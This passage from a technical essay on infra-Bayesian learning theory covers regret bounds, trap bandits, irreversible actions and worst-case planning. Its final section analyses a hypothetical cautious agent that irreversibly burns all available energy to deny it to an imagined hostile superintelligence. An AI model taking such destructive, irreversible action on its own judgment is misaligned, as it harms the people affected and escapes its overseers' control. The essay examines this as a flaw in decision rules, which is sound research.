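$$\tilde O\bigl(H\sqrt{S^3AT}\bigr).$$

The theorem requires the total reward of an episode to be bounded, roughly in the sense that Murphy can act so that the agent's expected reward from the rest of the episode never exceeds 1.

The main difficulty is that a credal set over next states can have any convex shape, so describing it may take infinitely many parameters. Appel and Kosoy avoid learning the full shape by replacing each model with a much cruder one. For every state and step, the crude model has one recommended action and, if the agent takes it, a lower bound on the average of the reward plus a value assigned to the next state. It places no constraint on what happens after any other action. For the tigers, the recommended action might be management, with a guaranteed minimum value for doing so and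 no constraint on years when the group does nothing. If the original model is true, so is the crude one, and an agent with low regret under the crude model also has low regret under the original.

An earlier bound for this setting comes from Tian and colleagues, who in 2020 studied Markov games with a learner that doesn't know the rules. In these games, two players' actions together determine what happens next. Murphy's choice from a credal set works just like an opponent's move, so a bound for such games also applies to robust decision processes. In *Linear Infra-Bayesian Bandits*, Kosoy describes the result as technically a robust regret bound, although Tian and colleagues were interested in zero-sum games and didn't present it that way.

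Appel and Kosoy give the earlier bound as $\tilde O(H^2S^{1/3}A^{1/3}T^{2/3})$. One factor of $H$ comes from a different limit on the total reward. If we remove that factor and ignore constants and logarithms, the newer bound is smaller only when $T > S^7A$. For 10 states and 4 actions, that means more than 40 million episodes.

The same work on Markov games helps explain why infra-Bayesian regret uses the worst-case value as its benchmark. It describes a family of robust decision processes in which competing with the best policy in hindsight leads to regret exponential in the episode length. The benchmark in Appel and Kosoy's bound avoids this exponential regret. But nobody had found a polynomial-time algorithm with $\sqrt T$ regret for these problems when they published, and they list this as an open question.

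### What the experiments tested

Aryal and colleagues tested their infra-Bayesian agent on a "trap bandit". One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world the better arm occasionally gives a reward of $-1000$.

The comparison included three agents. Two were Bayesian and assigned a probability to the world being risky. One of these always chose the action with the highest expected reward, and the other used Thompson sampling. The infra-Bayesian agent had Knightian uncertainty about whether the world was safe or risky, but an ordinary prior over which arm was better. All regret figures compare an agent with the best policy for the true world.

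| Actual probability of a risky world | Agent | Agent's probability of a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | infra-Bayesian | none | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 0.99 | Bayesian, greedy | 0.99 | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 0.99 | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.99 | 0.075 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 0.99 | Bayesian, greedy | 0.01 | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
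| 0.99 | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.01 | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 0.01 | infra-Bayesian | none | 0 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 0.01 | Bayesian, greedy | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 0.01 | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The numbers fit runs of 100 steps, with a catastrophe on 1% of pulls of the trapped arm. Each pull of that arm would then have an expected reward of $0.7-10=-9.3$, which is 9.6 less than the other arm. A median regret of 9.6 corresponds to one pull, and 609.6 corresponds to between 63 and 64 pulls.

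With an accurate prior, the greedy Bayesian agent did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one. The Thompson-sampling agent did worse in the median run, pulling the trapped arm three times instead of once, but slightly better at the 95th percentile. The infra-Bayesian agent beat the greedy one only when the greedy agent assigned a probability of 0.01 to a risky world whose true probability was 0.99. A smaller error might not have produced this advantage. Once a greedy agent has learned which arm pays out more often, it avoids that arm if it assigns the risky world a probability above 0.04, because $0.7-10\times 0.04=0.3$.

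When nearly all worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent did much worse. In a safe world, each pull of the inferior arm adds 0.4 to the regret, so the agent's median regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 wrong pulls out of 100. It used what it learned about the arms to avoid the better one. A longer run wouldn't help because, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, the agent's regret grows linearly with the number of steps. This doesn't contradict the theorems, which measure regret against the worst-case value instead of the best policy for the true world.

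Another test used a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts \$10 in a closed box if it expects the agent to leave a visible \$1 behind. Taking only the closed box is better if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the agent made the best choice at every accuracy tested. But the agent already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

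None of the tested environments contained an irreversible action. The "trap" in the trap bandit is only a large one-time loss. After a reward of $-1000$, both arms work exactly as before, so the agent can switch to the other arm and earn as much from then on as it could have at the start.

### How each setting limits lasting damage

In her thesis, Kosoy leaves problems with a persistent state to future work, though her theorem on finite-state laws covers some of them. The table compares the assumptions behind each result, using the symbols defined above.

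| Result | Setting | Regret bound | What prevents permanent damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* | linear robust bandits | $\tilde O(Z^2(\frac{1}{\text{sine}}+1)R\sqrt{WT})$, or order $\log T$ with a gap | no state |
| Appel and Kosoy, general theory | any class of robust bandits with a suitable estimator | $2T\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon+\alpha+2T\delta$ | no state carried between rounds |
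| Appel and Kosoy, linear case | linear robust bandits with finitely many actions and observations | $\tilde O(Z(\frac{1}{\text{sine}}+1)R\sqrt{WT})$ | no state |
| Kosoy and Pathak, ellipsoid learner | linear robust bandits on balls | $\tilde O(T^{2/3})$, in polynomial time | no state |
| Kosoy and Pathak, improved learner | linear robust bandits on balls | $\tilde O(\sqrt T)$, in polynomial time | no state |
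| Tian and colleagues | episodic Markov games | $\tilde O(H^2S^{1/3}A^{1/3}T^{2/3})$ | reset after every episode |
| Appel and Kosoy, episodic case | episodic robust Markov decision processes | $\tilde O(H\sqrt{S^3AT})$ | reset after every episode |
| Kosoy's theorem on finite-state laws | laws with finitely many states | average regret tends to zero | the agent can get from any state to any other, whatever Murphy does |

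## Do the bounds hold when an action cannot be undone?

The bounds do not hold in general when an action cannot be undone. An ordinary environment is a law with a single member, so the two Heaven or Hell environments form a class of two laws. Every policy has a regret of at least 1/2 under one of these laws. Learning a class requires low regret under every law in it, so neither this class nor any larger class that contains it is learnable.

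This makes traps harder to handle than non-realizability. Adding a law to a class can exclude foolish policies, as the law about multiples of 4 and 9 did, but it can never make an unlearnable class learnable. Matolcsi calls traps a big open question for both classical and infra-Bayesian theory, and a separate concern that infra-Bayesianism doesn't try to address.

### A safe action and an untried one

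Suppose an agent has a safe action, C, which gives a reward of 0.6 each time and doesn't restrict its later choices. It also has an action, B, that it has never tried. Choosing B gives a reward of 0.9 at that step and every later one under law L1, but 0 at all of those steps under law L2. B can't be undone under either law, and playing C reveals nothing about B.

The best policy under L1 chooses B at once and gets 0.9. The best policy under L2 never chooses B and gets 0.6. If the agent chooses B at the first step with probability $b$, and otherwise plays C for ever, its regret is

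$$0.3\,(1-b)\ \text{ under L1},\qquad 0.6\,b\ \text{ under L2}.$$

Raising $b$ lowers the first and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. This happens at $b=1/3$, where both are 0.2.

Waiting before choosing B doesn't help. An agent that plays C until step $t$ and then switches to B gets a share $1-\gamma^t$ of its discounted value from C and the rest from B. Its regrets are those above, with $b$ replaced by $\gamma^t$, or by the average of $\gamma^t$ if it picks $t$ at random. So no policy has a regret below 0.2 under both laws. With $\gamma=0.99$, an agent that plays C for 109 steps and then chooses B gets very close to 0.2 without randomising. With $\gamma=0.999$, it must wait about 1,100 steps, and its regret is no lower.

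A prior over the two laws doesn't remove the loss either. If L1 has probability $q$, the agent chooses B when $0.9q>0.6$. Its average regret under the prior is the smaller of $0.3q$ and $0.6(1-q)$, which is positive unless $q$ is 0 or 1. With $q=0.5$, the agent plays C forever, so if L1 is true, it gets 0.3 less than it could at every step and never learns that L1 is true.

The result is the same if the laws are only partial descriptions. Suppose L1 requires only that B yields an average reward of at least 0.9 at each step, and L2 places no constraint on what follows B. Murphy then gives exactly 0.9 under L1 and nothing under L2, so the figures don't change. But L2 is now true in every world in which C yields 0.6. The agent is therefore certain to have a true law with a worst-case value of 0.6, which is all that the theory requires in a non-realizable setting, yet the class is still unlearnable.

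The regret arises because the benchmark is an agent that knows which law holds. Suppose instead that there is only one hypothesis, under which a fair coin decides whether B yields 0.9 or 0. The best policy for this hypothesis can't depend on how the coin will land, and B's expected value is 0.45, so the policy is to play C. An agent that also plays C has no regret, even though B is as dangerous as before.

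### Why optimism stops working

IUCB and the ellipsoid learner assume the worst case within each hypothesis, but they are optimistic about which hypothesis is true. Here the most favourable hypothesis is L1, so an optimistic learner chooses B. The ellipsoid learner would try B even without L1, because it always starts with arms it has no data on.

If B were an ordinary bandit arm and L2 were true, the agent would earn 0 once, rule out L1 and play C from then on. It would lose 0.6 in total, for a regret of $0.6(1-\gamma)$. If B is final, the agent still rules out L1 after one step, but it loses 0.6 at every later step as well. That adds up to 600 over 1,000 steps, and its regret is 0.6 for every $\gamma$.

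The regret proofs for bandits rely on a limit to how much reward the agent can lose from each surprise. That limit can fail when an action cannot be undone, because the agent can then lose all its future reward from a single surprise.

Wei, Hong and Lu (2017), in *Online Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games*, describe the same danger for a learner that plays a game with unknown rules against an arbitrary opponent. Their algorithm, UCSG, keeps a set of plausible games, works out how much it could secure in each against the most harmful opponent, and acts as if the game where it could secure the most were the real one. They note that if the opponent could lock the learner in a bad state, the learner's regret would grow in proportion to time, because it wouldn't know early on which state to avoid. They therefore assume that no opponent can do this.

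### Getting back whatever Murphy does

Kosoy's theorem on finite-state laws makes a similar assumption. A class of infra-POMDPs with finitely many states is learnable if every member is communicating. An infra-POMDP is communicating if, for any two states, the agent has a policy that takes it from the first to the second with probability 1, whatever Murphy does within the law.

A simple learner shows why this helps, at least if there are finitely many laws and the agent can see which state it is in. The learner divides time into long blocks, and at the start of each one it picks the law with the highest worst-case value among those it hasn't rejected and follows that law's best policy. If its average reward over the block is clearly below the law's value, it rejects the law. A true law is very likely to survive these tests, and while it does, the learner only picks laws whose value is at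 least as high as the true law's. Each block then either earns about that much on average or eliminates a law, and there are only finitely many laws to eliminate.

The argument needs reversibility to ensure that the true law survives. A failed block may leave the agent in a bad state, and the agent can attain the true law's value in the next block only if it can recover with a loss that is small relative to the block's length. After choosing B in the example, the agent correctly rejects L1 and turns to L2, but L2 guarantees 0.6 only to an agent that hasn't chosen B.

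We can make B reversible by letting it lead to a second state, where the agent earns 0.9 per step under L1 and 0 under L2. After each step there, the agent can try to return to the first state, and both laws give a range for its probability of success. If the range is $[0.1, 1]$, each attempt succeeds with probability at least 0.1, whatever Murphy chooses. The agent is still in the second state after $n$ attempts with probability at most $0.9^n$, so its expected stay is at most 10 steps. Under L2, the agent then loses at most 6 units of expected reward in total by trying B, and the class is learnable. If the range is $[0, 1]$, Murphy can choose 0 every time. B is then as irreversible as before, and no policy has a regret below 0.2 under both laws.

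The real chance of success could be 0.5 in both cases. A world in which the agent can easily recover therefore counts as having a permanent trap if the agent's law is too vague about recovery. Coarse laws let the agent describe a complicated world truthfully, but the theorem applies to them only if they set a positive lower limit on the agent's chance of recovering.

It isn't enough that every attempt has some chance of success. A credal set is closed, so a law that allows every positive probability also allows 0. Even if we ruled out 0 by hand, Murphy could set the probability of success to 1/4 on the first attempt, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third, and so on. The agent would then stay in the second state for ever with probability

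$$\tfrac34\times\tfrac89\times\tfrac{15}{16}\times\dots=\tfrac12 .$$

An agent can stay trapped even if it could escape from every fixed environment the law allows. Suppose the second state has two doors, and exactly one of them is unlocked at any time. If the locks never change, the agent gets out by its second attempt. But if the law lets the locks change between attempts, a deterministic agent never gets out, because Murphy knows its policy and can always lock the door it is about to try. An agent that chooses by tossing a fair coin needs two attempts on average, but only if Murphy can't foresee the toss, which infra-Bayesian theory doesn't assume.

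The condition is sufficient for learning but not necessary. A class with a single law is always learnable, even if it has traps, because the agent can follow that law's best policy from the start. More generally, a trap does no harm if the agent can avoid it the same way under every law. For example, we can add the same action to every bandit in a learnable class, and have that action permanently end all reward. The resulting laws are not communicating, but the class is still learnable because the agent never has a reason to try the new action. B is a problem because it is the best action under one law and the worst under the other.

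### Resets and memory

The episodic bound in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* relies on resets to ensure recovery. An optimistic learner playing the B/C example in 20-step episodes would choose B in the first episode and lose $0.6\times 20=12$ under L2. Murphy can't prevent the reset, so C would be available again in the second episode, and the learner would by then know that B is worse.

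A mistake can lose more reward in a longer episode, and the bound of $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$ grows with the episode length $H$. If an episode's total reward is at most 1, regret can't exceed the number of episodes $T$, so the bound is informative only when $T>H^2S^3A$. The tiger model has two states and two actions, so with 20-year episodes the threshold is $400\times 8\times 2=6{,}400$ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The conservation group would need more than 6,400 episodes, each starting with a living population, before the bound became informative. For an agent with only one episode, the bound is larger than the total reward it could earn.

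Robust bandits have no states, but their environments can still have memory. Appel and Kosoy allow nature's choices to depend on everything that has happened so far. One of their examples is a robot working among people who may behave differently because of how it treated them earlier. But a bandit hypothesis only requires each arm's credal set to stay the same in every round, so no action can reduce the reward the hypothesis guarantees.

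An action can still permanently reduce any reward above the guaranteed level. Suppose the true hypothesis guarantees an average of 0.4 on arm 1 and 0.2 on arm 2. In reality, arm 1 pays 0.9 until the agent first pulls arm 2, and 0.4 from then on. This environment fits the hypothesis. An agent that pulls arm 2 once and then returns to arm 1 will earn 0.5 less per round from then on than an agent that always pulls arm 1. But it still earns the guaranteed 0.4, so its average reward doesn't fall short of the benchmark in the long run, and the regret bound holds.

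### Slow recovery

Bounds without resets contain a measure of how long recovery takes. Wei and colleagues use the diameter $D$, defined so that whatever fixed strategy the opponent follows, the learner can get from any state to any other in an expected time of at most $D$. With $S$ states, $A$ combinations of the two players' actions and $T$ steps, UCSG's regret is

$$\tilde O\bigl(\sqrt[3]{DS^2AT^2}\bigr).$$

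A bound that grows only as $\sqrt T$ holds under the much stronger assumption that play reaches every state within $D$ steps on average, no matter how the two sides act.

Jafarnia-Jahromi, Jain and Nayyar (2021), in *Learning Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Posterior Sampling*, improve the first bound to $\tilde O(HS\sqrt{AT})$, averaged over a prior on games. They still assume a finite diameter, which they explain as meaning that the agent can recover from bad states regardless of the opponent's strategy. Here $H$ is an upper bound on the bias span, not the length of an episode. The bias span measures how much total reward an agent can lose by starting in the worst state instead of the best, when its long-run average reward is the same from both.

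In the reversible version of the example, suppose the chance of return is at least $p$ per step. Getting back then takes at most $1/p$ steps on average, and the bias span under L2 is $0.6/p$. For $p=0.1$, these are 10 steps and 6 units of reward. For $p=0.001$, they are 1,000 steps and 600 units. Average regret under the second bound is proportional to $H/\sqrt T$, so if the bias span is 100 times as large, the agent needs 10,000 times as many steps to reach the same average regret.

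The next table gives the regret of an agent that chooses B at the first step under L2, sees that B gives no reward, and tries to return after every step. This regret is $0.6(1-\gamma)/(1-\gamma+\gamma p)$.

| Lowest chance of return per step | $\gamma=0.99$ | $\gamma=0.999$ | $\gamma=0.9999$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.055 | 0.006 | 0.0006 |
| 0.001 | 0.546 | 0.300 | 0.055 |
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

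A return probability of 0.001 satisfies the condition of Kosoy's theorem, and the regret tends to 0 as $\gamma$ tends to 1. But an agent with $\gamma=0.999$ has a horizon of only about 1,000 steps. Trying B gives it a regret of 0.3 under L2, and refusing B gives it a regret of 0.3 under L1, so by the same argument as before, no policy has a regret below 0.15 under both laws. B is therefore nearly a trap for this agent, even though the class is learnable.

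Regret depends more on how much reward a step loses than on whether the agent can undo it. Suppose an agent starts in an entrance hall that gives no reward, moves after one step to a room that gives a reward of 0.6 per step, and can never go back. The diameter is infinite, but the bias span is only 0.6. Models like this one are weakly communicating, meaning the agent can travel between any two states in some core set and can't stay outside that set forever. *Model Selection for Average Reward RL with Application to Utility Maximization (2024)* notes that some weakly communicating models have an infinite diameter but a finite bias span.

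Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues describe weak communication as the minimal assumption for regret to grow more slowly than time in one-player problems. This is reasonable for a learner that must handle any transition probabilities, but it does not hold for every class. The bandits with a ruinous extra action are a counterexample.

Efficient Bayesian methods have the same restriction. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, all the priors for which a polynomial-time algorithm is known to approach Bayes-optimality require models without irreversible transitions. Kosoy adds that the real world obviously doesn't meet this requirement, since an agent can jump off a cliff.

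### Hardness results from robust reinforcement learning

Research on robust Markov decision processes has found similar limits. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, 2026) considers an adversary who is weaker than Murphy because he picks one set of transition probabilities at the start and can't change it. The counterexample is again Heaven or Hell, where the adversary decides which action leads to Heaven and which to Hell. Wang and Si prove that every policy has an average regret of at least 1/2 against one of his choices. The impossibility therefore doesn't depend on Murphy's ability to react.

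Wang and Si also prove that if every model the adversary can pick is weakly communicating, some policy has an average regret that tends to zero in all of them. Any such policy also achieves the best possible worst-case average reward, which equals what the agent could earn if it knew the model and the adversary had picked the worst one. In their counterexample the two rewards differ, because an agent that knows the model earns 1 in either model, while one that doesn't can guarantee only 1/2, by tossing a coin.

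Missing information can cause lasting regret even if no state is a trap. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong et al., 2024) studies an agent that learns by trial and error in a training environment and is judged by its worst-case performance in all environments close to that one. The paper's hard example has a good state with reward 1 and a bad state with reward 0, in episodes of three steps. During training, the agent starts in the good state and always stays there. In the worst nearby environment, it moves to the bad state with probability $\rho$. One of two actions then gives it a better chance of returning, but the agent doesn't know which because it never visited the bad state during training.

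Suppose that $\rho=0.1$ and that the actions normally succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4. Preparing the wrong action lowers the worst-case reward of an episode by $0.1\times(0.9-0.4)=0.05$. Since training provides no information about the choice, every learner loses at least 0.025 per episode on average in one of the two possible cases, however long it trains. Making the bad state reachable doesn't necessarily help, because if the agent entered it in training with probability only $2^{-H}$, where $H$ is the episode length, it would need exponentially many episodes to learn what to do there.

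This result doesn't contradict the infra-Bayesian bounds for episodes, because the two use different kinds of regret. An infra-Bayesian agent learns in the same world where it earns its reward. If Murphy never moves it to the bad state, it keeps earning 1 per step and has no regret. If he does, the agent sees what its actions achieve there and can do better in later episodes. But the example has the same structure as the B/C problem, since two hypotheses make the same predictions about everything the agent can observe before it needs to tell them apart.

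Lu and colleagues show that learning becomes possible if the lowest worst-case value of any state is 0, for example because there are "fail states" that pay nothing and that the agent can't leave until the episode ends. The agent then doesn't need to learn how to act in the worst state, and their algorithm's regret over $K$ episodes grows only as $\sqrt K$. So a trap can make this problem easier, as long as the agent already knows that nothing it does there matters.

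For agents that never reset, much of the recent work measures long-run average reward and gives the learner a simulator that it can query about any action in any state. Such a learner can find out what B does without choosing it. Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, determine how many queries are necessary and sufficient, up to logarithmic factors. To find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-case average, a learner needs about

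$$\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2}\,\bigl(H+\sigma H^2\bigr)$$

samples, where $H$ is the bias span of the worst-case problem and $\sigma$ is the amount of probability the adversary can shift at each step. This is the rate when nothing else about the problem limits the bias span. With $\sigma=0.1$, increasing $H$ from 6 to 600 raises the expression in brackets from 9.6 to 36,600. Slow recovery is therefore expensive even for a learner that never has to make a real mistake.

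Yang and colleagues also assume that their models are unichain, which means that each fixed policy settles into the same set of recurring states wherever it starts. A reversible model may not meet this condition. For example, the version of the B/C example with a return probability of at least 0.1 isn't unichain, because a policy that plays C in the first state and never tries to leave the second would end up in different states depending on where it started.

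Lu, Chen and Si (2026) weaken this assumption in *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. The earlier guarantees they list all use a simulator and require conditions such as irreducibility, ergodicity or the unichain property. Their own result is the first of this kind to need only weak communication. If the adversary chooses from a ball in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another, the ball must also be small enough that the adversary can't remove any transition completely. With an escape probability of 0.1, the adversary could remove the escape once the radius reached $\ln(1/0.9)\approx 0.105$. With an escape probability of 0.001, a radius of about 0.001 would be enough.

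If the adversary can instead shift a fixed amount of probability to any state, Lu, Chen and Si's result doesn't require the original model to be weakly communicating. *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain (2025)* distinguishes models in which the agent can counter whichever transition probabilities the adversary picks from models in which the adversary can counter whatever fixed policy the agent follows. The best worst-case average can be the same from every starting state in either kind of model, because the agent can always leave a bad state in the first and the adversary can always push it into one in the second. The second explanation applies to Lu, Chen and Si's result, so the result doesn't show that the agent can recover from a trap.

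The B/C example with a final B shows how little it can mean to have no regret in the second case. Suppose L2 is true and Murphy can shift 0.01 of the probability at each step. Whenever the agent plays C, he moves it with probability 0.01 to the state that pays nothing for ever. The agent eventually ends up there whatever it does, so every policy has a worst-case average of 0. The agent has no regret because no other policy would have done better in the worst case.

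## Does planning for the worst case keep the agent out of traps?

An infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need a learnable class to make a decision. Under any prior over laws, it can choose the policy with the highest worst-case value. Kosoy has pointed out that the optimal policy is well defined even when the prior isn't learnable and no regret bound can hold. The rule therefore still selects an action when traps are possible, and because it is pessimistic, one might expect that action to be safe.

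Kosoy hasn't claimed that planning for the worst case keeps an agent out of traps. In the discussion under the 2020 introduction to infra-Bayesianism, a researcher noted that his own pessimistic agents, which avoid traps with a mentor's help, choose actions in a similar way to infra-Bayesian agents. Kosoy replied that infra-Bayesianism is, to a first approximation, orthogonal to the problem of traps. She also told the AXRP podcast that optimality guarantees usually assume the agent can't do itself irreversible harm, and that how to act without this assumption is a different question.

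The rule works only if a best policy exists. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes an agent that gets a single, undiscounted reward of $1-1/t$ if it first takes a certain action at step $t$. Acting one step later always earns more, but never acting earns nothing, so no policy is best. Discounting removes this problem if the agent has finitely many actions and observations. Even then, the best policy may be too hard to compute. Approximating Bayes-optimal behaviour with traps is NP-hard, and this result applies here too because an ordinary Bayesian prior is a special case of a prior over laws.

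### One law instead of two

In the B/C example, C gives 0.6 at every step and leaves every option available. B is irreversible and gives 0.9 at every step under L1 and 0 under L2. An agent that assigns each law a probability of 1/2 plays C, with an average regret of 0.15.

If the designer replaces the two laws with the single hypothesis in which a fair coin decides what B does, the agent still plays C but has no regret. Kosoy has noted that a policy's value under a prior doesn't depend on how the designer divides the prior into hypotheses, but its regret does.

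Now suppose the agent has no probabilities for L1 and L2 and uses Knightian uncertainty to merge them into a single law. The merged law also includes their mixtures, so B gives 0.9 forever with some unknown probability between 0 and 1, and otherwise gives 0 forever. In the worst case, B is worth 0 and C is worth 0.6. Playing C until step $t$ and then switching to B is worth $0.6(1-\gamma^t)$ in the worst case, which is less than 0.6, so the agent plays C forever and has no regret.

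Planning for the worst case keeps the agent out of the trap if L2 is true. If L1 is true, the agent gives up 0.3 at every step and never learns that L1 is true, because C provides no information about B.

A Bayesian agent chooses B when it assigns L1 a probability above 2/3. Suppose it assigns 0.9. If L1 holds in nine out of ten such situations, the Bayesian agent averages 0.81 and the cautious agent 0.6. If L1 holds in only half of them, the Bayesian agent averages 0.45, while the cautious agent still averages 0.6. So caution is worth more when the agent has little reason to trust its probabilities.

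An agent can also be partly cautious. If it knows that L1 has a probability of at least 0.7, the worst case for B is $0.7\times 0.9=0.63$, and it chooses B. If it knows only that the probability is at least 0.6, the worst case for B is 0.54, and it chooses C. An upper bound on the probability wouldn't change either choice, because B does worst when the probability is lowest.

### A lower benchmark

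L1 and L2 form an unlearnable class, while the merged law alone forms a learnable one. The world and its traps are the same in both cases, but merging the laws lowers the benchmark for the case where L1 is true. Instead of competing with a policy that earns 0.9, the agent only has to match the 0.6 that C guarantees.

The change can also be gradual. Suppose the class contains L2 and a weaker version of L1. Under this weaker law, B gives 0.9 forever with probability at least $p$ and might otherwise give nothing, so the best worst-case value is the larger of 0.6 and $0.9p$. For $p$ above 2/3, balancing the two regrets as before shows that no policy can keep both below $0.6-0.4/p$.

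| Guaranteed probability that B gives 0.9 | Best worst-case value under the weaker law | Lowest regret achievable under both laws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| 2/3 or less | 0.60 | 0 |

If the guaranteed probability is 2/3 or less, C is the best policy under both laws, so the class is learnable. A vaguer law can therefore make a class with traps learnable, but only because the guaranteed probability is lower.

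Adding the merged law to the original class doesn't help unless the designer also removes L1, because L1's benchmark of 0.9 would still apply. The square-free sequence required the opposite change, a more detailed law that excluded a wasteful policy. Ruling out waste requires laws that describe more of the world, but if those laws conflict about an irreversible action, the class may stop being learnable.

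One result listed in Kosoy's agenda is that laws can express a very large variety of guarantees. A designer who wants the agent to earn at least 0.6 on average can therefore write a law under which the best achievable value is 0.6. To write that law, the designer must already know that C is safe.

Merging can also remove a useful reason to explore. Suppose a third action earns nothing for one step, reveals whether L1 or L2 is true, and leaves B and C available. With $\gamma=0.99$, an agent that takes this test first earns 0.891 under L1 and 0.594 under L2. Its regrets are 0.009 and 0.006, and both tend to 0 as $\gamma$ tends to 1, so the class of two laws is now learnable without merging. An agent that assigns equal probability to the two laws values the test at 0.7425 and takes it.

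An agent with the merged law refuses to test. The worst case after the test is L2, where the information is useless and the agent has lost one step's reward, so testing is worth 0.594, while playing C at once is worth 0.6. If L1 is true, the agent has turned down a permanent gain of 0.3 per step to avoid losing 0.6 once. Even if the test lost no reward, the agent would only be indifferent to it.

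### When no action is safe

The merged law protects the agent in the B/C example because C has a high worst-case value. In the Heaven or Hell problem, no action has one. The agent must press a left or a right button. One leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever, and a single law leaves open which is which. Each button has a worst-case value of 0, so every deterministic policy is optimal and has no regret. The class is therefore learnable, but this doesn't guarantee the agent any reward above 0.

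Ties like this arise whenever a law constrains Murphy too little. One reader of the 2020 introduction imagined a chess game in which the agent knows only that the next position will be legal. Murphy can answer any move with a checkmate, so no move is better than another. Appel agreed that such a constraint is too loose to produce interesting behaviour.

As with the bets on an unknown urn, the agent can raise its worst-case value to 0.5 by tossing a fair coin to choose a button, if Murphy must fix which button is good without knowing how the coin will land. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy. Kosoy notes in the agenda that infra-Bayesianism can be recast as a zero-sum game against Murphy, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and hiding one's choice often helps in such games.

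How much the coin helps depends on what the law allows:

| What the law allows | Worst-case value of using the coin |
|---|---|
| The coin is fair and Murphy can't foresee the result | 0.5 |
| Murphy can't foresee the result, but heads may have any probability from 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 |
| The coin is fair, but Murphy foresees the result with probability 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Murphy always foresees the result | 0 |

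Appel and Kosoy wanted their theory to cover all such cases. Their examples include a nanobot too small to hold a good random number generator, and an opponent who can read the odds the agent uses but not the outcome. Against that opponent, flipping a fair coin still guarantees the agent 0.5, because knowing the odds doesn't reveal which button the agent will press.

Even if the agent chooses by flipping a perfect coin, it ends up in Hell half the time and can't leave. Randomizing also doesn't help in the B/C example, where choosing B with probability $b$ lowers the worst-case value from 0.6 to $0.6(1-b)$.

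Without a coin, even a small probability on a more specific law can break the tie. If the agent gives a probability of 0.99 to the law that leaves everything open, and 0.01 to a law under which the left button is the good one, pressing left is worth 0.01 and pressing right is worth 0. The agent presses left, although the law with probability 0.99 favors neither button. Appel described a similar case, in which each hypothesis predicts disaster unless the agent follows a particular sequence of actions. The agent follows the sequence whose hypothesis has the highest probability. Appel noted that AIXI does much the same.

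### Total ignorance doesn't make the agent careful

A designer might try to make an agent cautious by giving some probability to a law under which anything can happen. Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.95 to L1, under which B gives 0.9 and C gives 0.6, and 0.05 to this law of total ignorance. Under the second law, Murphy can ensure that the agent gets 0 after either action. B is then worth $0.95\times 0.9=0.855$ and C $0.95\times 0.6=0.57$, so the agent chooses B.

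Raising the probability of total ignorance doesn't change the agent's choice, because it lowers the values of B and C by the same factor. At 0.99, B is worth 0.009 and C is worth 0.006, so the agent still takes an irreversible action based on a law it considers 1% likely.

The result is different if the second law is L2, under which B is a trap and C is safe. If L2 has probability $w$, B is worth $0.9(1-w)$ and C is worth 0.6, so the agent plays C once $w$ is above 1/3, the same threshold as for a Bayesian agent. The agent is pessimistic within each law but weighs the laws against each other as a Bayesian would, so it still plays B when there is a 5% chance that B is a trap.

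The result is the same if the second law places no constraints on what happens after B, as long as it still guarantees 0.6 for C. The agent is protected because it knows C is safe, and ignorance about B alone wouldn't be enough.

The meteor that might hit the bandit player likewise doesn't affect the decision, because it gives every policy the same value. Appel added that the same is true of a "meteor of bliss", which makes everything wonderful whatever the agent does.

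The reader's "tearful goodbyes" still have some value when a meteor is coming. But as Appel replied, an agent that assigns the meteor an ordinary probability will say them only if it loses very little in the normal game by doing so.

Playing C gives up a reward of 0.3 per step if L1 is true. Suppose the second law guarantees an average reward of 0 after B and $c$ after C. The agent then plays C only if the probability of this law is above $0.3/(0.3+c)$.

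| Reward that C guarantees under the second law | Probability the second law needs before the agent plays C |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | above 0.33 |
| 0.3 | above 0.50 |
| 0.1 | above 0.75 |
| 0 | no probability below 1 is enough |

The less the agent can save by being careful, the more likely the danger has to be before the agent chooses caution. This is sensible if the safe option, C, really saves very little. But a law can also guarantee little for C because the agent knows little about it. In that case, the agent's ignorance about the safe option makes it more willing to try the dangerous one.

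### When caution is destructive

In the examples so far, the cautious option has been to leave things as they are. But another reader imagined a hypothesis under which a hostile superintelligence can do more damage the more energy is available. An agent planning for the worst might then take the irreversible step of burning all the energy it could, so that none was left for the superintelligence.

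Appel replied by comparing this hypothesis with one in which the world behaves normally. Suppose acting normally is worth 1 in the normal world and 0 if the enemy exists, while burning the energy is worth 0.2 either way. If the enemy has probability $w$, acting normally is worth $1-w$, so the agent burns the energy only if $w$ is above 0.8. But if the designer merges the two hypotheses into one law, the worst-case value is 0 for acting normally and 0.2 for burning the energy, so the agent burns the energy however unlikely the enemy is.

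The same kind of merging that kept the agent away from B now makes it do something it can't undo. In both examples, the agent picks the option with the higher guaranteed reward, and that option can involve destroying things or leaving them alone.

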